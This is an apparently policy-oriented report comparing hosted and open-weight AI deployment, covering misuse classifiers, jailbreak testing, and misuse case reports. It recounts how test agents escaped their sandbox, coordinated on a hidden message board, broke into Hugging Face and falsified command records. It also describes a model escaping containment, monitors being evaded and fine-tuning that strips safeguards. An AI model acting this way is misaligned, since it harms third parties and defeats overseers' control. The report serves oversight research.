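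The suspicion about market position has some merit, since Anthropic would lose customers to a distilled competitor even if that competitor were safe. But safety is also a concern. A distilled model may pick up dangerous abilities without the safeguards, and if its maker publishes the weights, nobody can recall it.

One way to separate the two concerns is to look at which abilities a developer tries to protect. A company that cared only about misuse would object when a rival learned to write attack code, but not when it learned to summarize contracts. Meta's conditions apply to outputs on any subject, so they protect more than public safety.

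Theft of the weights is different because the thief gets the whole model at once without paying. Shevlane includes defences against it among the basic measures of structured access, but how much a developer spends on them does not show whether it thinks the model is valuable or dangerous.

### The argument that developers host for control

Developers' statements offer limited evidence that they host their models in order to control users. OpenAI said that it wanted to be able to respond to misuse, but it put revenue first, and it has an interest in appearing responsible. Amazon and Meta argue for open weights on the grounds that they give users more control.

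Hosting a model gives its developer control over users that it would lose by publishing the weights. This control need not be the reason for hosting, since a company that hosts only for revenue gets the same control.

Running costs do not explain why developers keep weights private, since inference hosts run other companies' models cheaply. The argument that developers want control also depends on this premise, but revenue remains another possible explanation.

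The conclusion also requires showing that revenue can't explain the private weights, and the argument fails to do this. Meta released its main models when it did not sell access, and began to withhold the best ones when it planned to sell it. Amazon, which earns money from computing whichever model people run, published Ergo and put a condition on rival hosts. The best evidence for another motive is Muse Spark, which Meta withheld in April 2026 while selling almost no access. But Meta was already planning to charge for its models, and it could also have been protecting its know-how.

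The best argument that the wish for control drives centralized deployment is that developers sometimes give up money for control, which a company interested only in revenue would not do. In 2020 OpenAI refused customers who wanted to send spam or flood social media with fake supporters, and it reviewed every application before launch. Anthropic adopted its 30-day record-keeping rule even though it expected the rule to put business at risk.

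These companies evidently wanted some control over how people used their models, and were willing to give something up for it. But these choices concerned services they were already selling, so they are better evidence of how the companies treat customers than of why they withhold weights. The leading developers probably withhold weights mainly to earn money from access and protect their lead, but also because they fear misuse, especially of their strongest models. The evidence is too thin to say how much this fear influences them, or whether any of them would release their weights without it.

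The claim about control is more plausible if control is meant in Marglin's sense. The merchants he described made themselves indispensable, for profit, by leaving workers with nobody else to sell to. A developer that withholds its weights controls access to the model and earns revenue from that access, because customers must go through the developer for every request. Control and revenue are therefore parts of the same explanation. But a developer can have this kind of control without reading any requests, just as the owners of the knitting shops collected rent without watching anyone knit.

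## How hosted providers detect and stop misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic both look for misuse of their hosted models, meaning anything their rules forbid, from spam to weapons design. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3. It had prepared for propaganda and malware, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had capped the length of GPT-3's replies to hinder propaganda, but a trial showed that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI then dropped the waiting list for its API because it was more confident that it could catch misuse after letting customers in.

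### One request through the layers

The provider of a hosted model can check a user's account before the user asks for something dangerous, such as how to make a virus more infectious. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and it looks for signs that an account is operating from one of those countries or belongs to an unauthorized reseller. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company can then demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it.

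Next, a program called a classifier scores how likely the request is to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's design, which starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while handling the conversation. The probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, it takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model takes about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high, a separate language model trained as a classifier scores the request and the reply together. The service combines the two scores and can cut off the reply partway through.

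The model may also refuse, because developers train models to turn down harmful requests. This training can fail when a user tells a plausible story, but the classifier gives the provider a second chance to catch the request. If the service answers, it can add a watermark or label that identifies the output as AI-generated. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people who run a model locally can omit such labels.

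Later, software and staff can search stored conversations for patterns that no single exchange reveals. The provider can then suspend the account involved, look for others linked to it, warn victims, and pass evidence to the authorities or to other AI companies. The classifier and the refusal work within seconds, so they can prevent a harmful answer, but a review of records may take days or weeks and can only cut short a campaign that is still under way.

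### A hundred conversations in ten million

Harmful conversations are rare, so most of an accurate classifier's alarms can still be false. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a second classifier checks those, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones, 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones will remain flagged.

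| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **All conversations** | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| **Flagged by the first classifier** | 90 | About 10,000 |
| **Flagged by both** | 81 | About 100 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of the first classifier's alarms are real. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, a day's alarms take about 840 hours to check, which is a full working day for 105 people. After the second stage, almost half the alarms are real and two people can check them all, but the service misses 19 harmful conversations instead of 10.

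The second stage helps this much only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, which is one reason they combine a probe with a separate classifier.

How many false alarms a provider can accept depends on what it does next. A user whose harmless question is refused can rephrase it, but wrongly closing an account may halt a business, and a mistaken report to the police could do more harm. Keeping records lets the provider wait for more evidence before taking these steps. If each harmless conversation has a one in a thousand chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a customer with 20 conversations has about a one in a million chance of three flags. In practice, false alarms cluster on certain accounts. A virologist, for example, asks about viruses every day,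 so three flags on a virologist's account are much weaker evidence of misuse than three on an accountant's.

### How well the classifiers work

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of Anthropic's system by asking people to find jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

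| | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate checks on request and reply** | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| **One classifier for both together** | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| **Cheap classifier, then a better one** | 28 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| **Probe, then a classifier** | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

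The fall in cost is large and easy to verify, but the gain in security is less certain because it rests on so few discovered weaknesses. Testers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the first version's rate. In about 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the newest version got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme did get such answers from the third version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

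Attackers who get past the safeguards may also get worse answers. Two attacks on an earlier system lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, because the model had to work with scrambled text.

Anthropic tried the newest version on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, the imaginary service with 10 million conversations a day would have 550,000 second-stage checks and 5,000 refusals daily. If only 100 of those conversations were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. Nobody knows how much of Anthropic's real traffic is harmful, so the trial can't show how much misuse the system catches. The tests covered only weapons capable of mass casualties, and fraud or propaganda may be harder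 to recognize.

Outside testers have found that the strength of safeguards varies widely by subject and company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, based its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on two years of testing. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) says that the institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested, though the time needed to find a general jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, reports that finding one took five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Davies therefore attributes the progress to engineering effort, and companies seem to have put most of that effort into biology.

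FAR.AI, a research group, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no general jailbreak for either that would cost less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, and the estimated cost varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. A $14,000 cost would deter most fraudsters but not an intelligence service.

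Providers can use such tests to repair their systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that American and British government testers could bypass an early classifier by adding certain false statements to a request. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

### What providers caught, and when

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* names Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians ran a fake research organization in Latin America. Its local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, wrote much of its published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT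 to forge “leaked” documents. The Iranians invented seven Western journalists and produced nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

OpenAI stopped both campaigns after their stories had begun to spread. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. In such reports, the operators boasted that news outlets had picked up their stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. They had a reason to exaggerate to their bosses, but OpenAI checked independently and found that stories placed in established media had travelled further than posts from fake accounts. The ban did not undo that spread, and its main benefit was probably exposure, since the operators' paperwork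 helped tie Russia to some campaigns that nobody had publicly linked to it before.

OpenAI had made similar discoveries earlier in the year. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel.

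Anthropic's best-known case is a hacking campaign that it detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the practical work. The hackers claimed to be security staff testing their clients' defences and divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate. Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities.

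Anthropic did not necessarily save the other 25 or so targets. Some attacks may have failed for ordinary reasons, and Claude hindered the hackers by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers the eight months to August. In most of its larger cases the company acted after some harm had occurred:

| | What had happened before Anthropic acted |
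|---|---|
| **Russian espionage** | Hackers stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| **ShinyHunters, an extortion network** | Hackers took over a terabyte of data from one technology company |
| **Fake dating apps** | At least 25,000 people chatted with invented profiles in two weeks |
| **Weapons engineers in Yemen** | They test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed |
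| **Research to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous** | A classifier blocked the requests, but the research continued |

The chikungunya case is the clearest example of a safeguard working in time. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Investigators then traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists.

All these accounts come from the companies that caught the misuse. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and neither company can count the misuse it failed to notice. The reports therefore show that hosted providers catch some serious misuse, but not what share of it. Companies can also use such reports to look vigilant. The admissions of failure are more believable, since a company has little reason to invent them. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards blocked many but not all of the Yemeni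 engineers' requests, and that the engineers already had a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

### Work split across accounts and services

A classifier checks one conversation at a time, so people who break a project into innocent-looking parts have a better chance of avoiding detection. An Iranian group used free Claude accounts to build surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that the safeguards worked less consistently when the group spread the work over smaller sessions. Some projects have no suspicious parts. One Russian buyer used Claude to get around European trade controls, and each request was for something like a price quotation or a list of suppliers.

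Stored records help a provider connect the parts of an operation, but they cover only its own service. The studio behind the dating apps used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human staff, and an image model for profile pictures. Nothing in an individual chat showed that the customer was being deceived. Tse and colleagues note that even API providers have a narrow view of what customers do with a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also found that offenders increasingly combined several companies' models. Anthropic told other AI companies what it knew about the dating apps, and such exchanges may be the only way to see an entire operation of this kind.

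Account checks fail when an attacker uses somebody else's account. One hacker attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use a model. To Anthropic, the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. People with many identities can also evade bans easily. When Anthropic closed a group of accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. The operator of the chikungunya platform also returned within days.

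People whom one provider turns away can try another. The same operator reprogrammed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and had a test to check that questions Claude would normally refuse did not reach it. OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a user who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort also used Chinese models on local machines. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the finished system, which runs on local models.

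Turning a user away can still be worthwhile if the other models they can use are less capable. Anthropic's classifiers limited a researcher working on bird flu to the company's weakest models, which it estimated gave mostly clerical help. This benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up with hosted ones.

### Checking who is asking

The same request can be dangerous from one person and useful from another. For example, hosted models refused when Hugging Face's staff asked them to analyse an attack on the company. A provider can address this by checking who its customers are and giving approved ones abilities it withholds from everyone else.

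Anthropic limits how people can use its strongest models of 2026. The public can use Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards restrict many biology questions whose answers have both medical and military uses. Claude Mythos 5 is not available to the general public. Anthropic now argues that trusted user programmes are the only safe option for advanced biology. In such a programme, it would look at a customer's account and institution to decide whether the customer is legitimate, and keep some records to detect misuse.

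The argument rests partly on cases the classifier let through. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene that disables the immune response, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus stronger. Two other researchers redesigned venoms and toxins. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. A stricter classifier would also have blocked research on painkillers.

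A provider that checks identity learns who the customer is but not what the customer will do with the answer. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not claim that any of the scientists involved meant harm.

Criminals can also get past identity checks. One Russian-speaking group had automated this on trading and marketplace sites, and tricked real people into verifying themselves for it. Each partner with special access to a model is also another target for thieves. The same group later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says that every attempt to reach the model failed, but the group did steal working keys from one company that sold AI services.

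Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. Tighter access and stronger filters may explain this, but the public could use Fable 5 for only part of the period the report covers, and many offenders evidently found older models good enough.

### The privacy cost

To find misuse, a provider has to scan everyone's conversations and read some of them. In the example with 10 million conversations, the second classifier keeps staff from opening thousands of harmless ones a day, so it protects privacy as well as saving labour.

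Investigators may also see the secrets of people who never chose the service. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI and DeepSeek of quietly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the replies as training data. The forwarded material included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance data on one person from a network of hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The senders thought they were using a Chinese model, and probably didn't know that an American company had received their data or that its investigators would describe it in a public report.

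A contract that bars the provider from keeping records prevents much of this exposure, but it also protects offenders. The chikungunya platform used a service with such a contract to hide its requests, and its users continued to reach Claude through no-retention partners after the May bans. Customers will tend to want more privacy than is best for everyone, because a law firm that insists on such a contract puts other people at risk, not itself.

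### When a provider could act but does not

All these safeguards depend on the provider's willingness to use them. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. A more serious failure came to light at the start of 2026. Users of the social network X were asking Grok, the AI model made by X's owner, xAI, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly in reply.

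xAI did not have to search private records or piece together clues from several accounts. It ran the model, and its own network displayed both the requests and the pictures. On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but left the practice possible for anyone who paid. In the middle of the month it announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation.

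Because xAI hosted Grok, it could change the rules for every user at once. It could have done so when the first pictures appeared, but it waited until regulators had stepped in before announcing the broader block.

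## How hosting helps a developer correct or halt the model itself

A model can also cause harm that no user asked for. A chatbot may encourage a foolish plan, or an agent may break into a computer that has nothing to do with its task. The developer then has to change or stop the model, because closing users' accounts doesn't help when the fault is in the model. Changing or stopping it is much easier when every copy runs on machines the developer controls.

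### What holding the only copy allows

The fastest way for a developer to correct a hosted model is to rewrite the standing instructions that the service adds to every conversation. If that isn't enough, the developer can send all new requests to an older version of the model. OpenAI did both in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. It released the update on a Friday, changed the instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The switch took about a day and users didn't have to install anything, but it could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice. Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements looked good.

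A developer can also withdraw a model completely, as Anthropic did under a government order in June 2026, or hold it back before release. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of unauthorized behaviour. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". A company that publishes its weights can also delay a release, but it cannot replace copies that people have already downloaded.

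Stored records help a developer find faults that nobody noticed at the time. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had left the test environment and reached real systems. Two of the affected companies did not know this had happened until Anthropic told them.

Records can also serve as tests. OpenAI replayed situations in which a model used by its staff had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low in severity. In one of the missed actions, the model tried to get into other employees' machines without a good reason, which some people would rate as more severe.

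### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server, and then a way to reach the internet. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were unsolved ones, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

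METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Most agents already had the answers they needed to submit, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring software would check how they had got them. The break-in therefore did not improve their scores.

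Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated because it had no authorization, then carried on when a different agent posted "GO" on the board, although no human had approved anything.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet |
| **4–8 July** | Agents overload the server; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board, and resumes the tests; agents set up a new board |
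| **10–13 July** | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| **19 July** | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test runs |
| **20–21 July** | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and says so publicly |

Throughout the nearly eight weeks between late May and 19 July, OpenAI could have stopped these agents. It did not because the people who dealt with the overloaded server did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They repaired the server but left the model's behaviour unchanged, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

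Once OpenAI understood the problem, it quickly stopped the runs, locked away the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage, and delayed further training. But OpenAI had never released that model, and a company that planned to publish it would have had the same control at this stage. The case is therefore better evidence for testing models thoroughly before release than for hosting them afterwards. Hosting does help with GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part on a smaller scale, because OpenAI still holds the weights and can correct the model for all its customers.

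### What outside investigators could establish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Because OpenAI ran all the agents, it could collect most of this evidence in one place. If 1,200 strangers had run the agents on their own computers, investigators would have needed to find each of them and ask for their records.

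OpenAI also decided much of what the investigators could examine. It set the dates they covered, and the agreement let it remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it made some judgment calls partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

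The findings about the agents' conduct are fairly believable because they embarrass the company that supplied the evidence. They provide much less evidence about whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. The main source on that question is OpenAI's admission that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

### The September pause and the 35-second halt

On 20 September another research model got around its network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that someone acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until a person stopped it.

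OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, along with internal work in which those models used tools. ChatGPT and the public API kept running. OpenAI also abandoned a training run and planned a new one with more work on the model's behaviour. This was its second pause of the year. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced in August that OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

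OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs, described in its *Control Room*. An agent needs new output from the model for every step it takes. When monitoring software or staff decide to stop a job, Control Room marks it as ended, and the machines that run the model refuse its requests. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because those machines briefly store earlier permissions. An agent that takes a step every five seconds could take seven more in that time. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the machines refuse all requests until it is working again. This safeguard matters because the agents in July had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

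A halt only prevents the model from choosing another action. A program that an agent has already started on someone else's computer may keep running, and the computer's owner has to find and remove it.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person or monitoring software decides to stop the job. Under rules announced in August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and otherwise had to pause the job. The decision could therefore take an hour, about a hundred times as long as the halt itself. Automatic stops can shorten this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's newer safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically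 if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet.

### Why nobody outside noticed

ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery within days and complained publicly. No customers were using the agents in the July tests, and no regulator was following the tests. Hugging Face discovered the break-in because it was the victim, and announced the attack three days before OpenAI's alert.

OpenAI was also running these tests with reduced safeguards, to find out what the models could do. After the incident, it measured how often a model tried to break into the systems around it during this kind of test, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, warns that models are running without guardrails inside AI companies. A developer may have good reasons to test a model in this state,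 but such tests need stronger monitoring, and OpenAI was not running its usual monitors on them.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Customers don't see internal tests and can't easily reward a company for monitoring them, which makes this monitoring an obvious expense to cut.

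Outsiders also depend on the developer to tell them what happened. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding details of the break-in, while OpenAI promised a report without giving a date. The report came out a month later. TechRadar describes a similar incident, involving a German wiki forum, that OpenAI did not disclose for weeks. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. That explanation is reasonable for minor faults in training, but much less persuasive when an agent has interfered with somebody else's website.

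### Whether people can interpret the records

A developer can store every word a model produces and still fail to understand what it was doing. METR's three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". About 7% of the records they evaluated were also partly false, because agents had found a way to make it look as though they had run a different command. All the falsification METR found was small in scale, but it shows that a developer needs to keep records where the model cannot alter them.

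*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, examined how such work could become harder, drawing partly on 25 interviews with experts. In December, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that this was happening. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In one set of tests, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the closed environments that developers use for testing. Recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

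This weakens one of the main advantages of hosting. OpenAI's estimate that it could have caught the July agents a day early depends on monitors that read chains of thought, and the agents in that incident wrote down their plans in great detail. A later model might carry out a similar attack and leave a much less informative record. OpenAI also uses detectors that, like Anthropic's probes, don't need the model to write anything down. But the institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

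People who run an open-weight model can read its reasoning, just as a host can, but a host can also compare records from many users and stop all the affected jobs. Outsiders usually see less of a hosted model's reasoning. Even METR could publish only thirty passages word for word, because OpenAI wanted to protect its intellectual property.

### When everybody shares a fault

One objection to centralized deployment is that a fault in a widely used model affects everyone at once. Suppose a million people use the same model, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault. If they were instead divided equally among ten models whose faults were unrelated, the average number of people affected would stay the same:

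| | One model | Ten unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| **Average number affected by a round of updates** | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Chance that anyone is affected** | 1% | 9.6% |
| **Chance that everyone is affected** | 1% | Practically zero |

Using a variety of models replaces a rare failure of the whole system with more frequent failures of small parts of it. This helps a lot if people can switch to an unaffected model, as a hospital might if its usual one started misreading test results. It helps less with harms like bad personal advice, where each victim is harmed about as much no matter how many others are affected.

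The objection also applies to popular open-weight models, since every copy starts with the same weights. Models from separate developers may not be unrelated either, because developers often train on similar text and a distilled model can pick up faults from the model it learned from.

The July incident is a more worrying example of a shared fault because the agents affected one another. Many made the same wrong assumption about the scoring, and the message board let them act on it together. A second copy of a model may therefore be a weaker check on the first than a person or a different model would be. Copies don't always behave alike, though, since some of the agents refused to join.

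Hosting makes it easier to repair a fault that affects every user, but it also lets a bad update reach everyone before anyone notices the problem. People who download weights switch versions at different times, so some will still be using the old model when others discover what is wrong with the new one. A developer that hosts its model can get much of the same protection by releasing an update to a small share of users first and keeping the previous version ready to restore.

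## What oversight is lost and kept when weights are released

OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If OpenAI found a serious fault in it, the company could publish a corrected version, but the copies on other people's machines would keep working as before. A developer that hosts a model can still release its weights later, but it can't undo the release.

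After release, the developer also has no record of users' requests, so it can't notice when someone splits an attack into many harmless-looking steps. If it hears about the attack from somebody else, it has no account to suspend. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, point out that fixes reach only the users who choose to install them.

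The framework leaves out the risk of people losing control of a model, on the grounds that there was no substantial evidence that release increases it. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests one way it could. OpenAI ended that incident by stopping its own jobs. If hundreds of separate people had been running the agents, each would have had to notice the problem and stop their own copy.

### Why safeguards come off

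Some of a hosted model's safeguards are separate programs, such as classifiers that screen requests, and people who run the model themselves can leave these out. Refusals come from training, which adjusts the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again.

Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by how many steps of fine-tuning it withstands. Each step changes the weights slightly using a batch of examples. *Open Technical Problems*, a review by Casper and colleagues, reports that standard safety training fails within dozens of steps, as does "unlearning", which tries to make a finished model forget a subject. The inventors of tougher methods often report that theirs last thousands of steps, but when other researchers attacked these methods, the best lasted only several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars.

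Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, since everyone else can download the altered copy. This has already happened with image models, and modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A company can also weaken safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

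A developer can avoid some of this by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses before training their models. The models did as well as others on general tests but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. They resisted fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

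That is many times the several hundred steps that other methods withstood, but the figure comes from the researchers who built the filter. O'Brien and Casper are also the first two names on *Open Technical Problems*, which treats filtering as one of the more promising safeguards. They acknowledge that the filter removed many harmless documents and that the model could still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A hosted service could watch for that, but a person running the model alone would face no such check. An attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective.

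Filtering seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole field of science from the training data. It is much less promising against hacking, because repairing software takes much the same knowledge as attacking it. A model that reasons well might also work out some of the missing knowledge from what it did learn.

### Testing and staging before release

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, several of them basic. For example, researchers have not agreed on which changes to a model a developer should test before release, and they don't know whether any model can resist tampering well enough to prevent much misuse.

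A developer tests an altered version of its own model by removing the model's refusals and measuring what it can then do. In October 2025, Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released that year. The documentation for six mentioned some safety screening of training data. Only gpt-oss came with a report of tests on altered versions, and none of the documentation described tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace copies. Some developers may have taken these steps without documenting them, but outsiders had no way to tell.

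The American company Thinking Machines did run such tests before it released its Inkling models in 2026. It trained versions to comply with harmful requests and tried them on tasks involving weapons and hacking, according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. These versions did no better than open-weight models that were already available. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling and found nothing that would meaningfully increase the danger.

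A developer can also release a model in stages. It might first give trusted partners access through an API, then open the API to the public, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Hosted fine-tuning could come in between, since it lets customers adapt the model while the developer keeps the weights and can still cut off customers' access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to release instead of a choice between open and closed. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Under their scheme, a developer may publish a green model with basic precautions, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should hold back a red one. Because developers lose many later controls when they release the weights, Tse and colleagues would call an open-weight model dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

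Their example of staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. Security partners tested it first, then Z.ai released the API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

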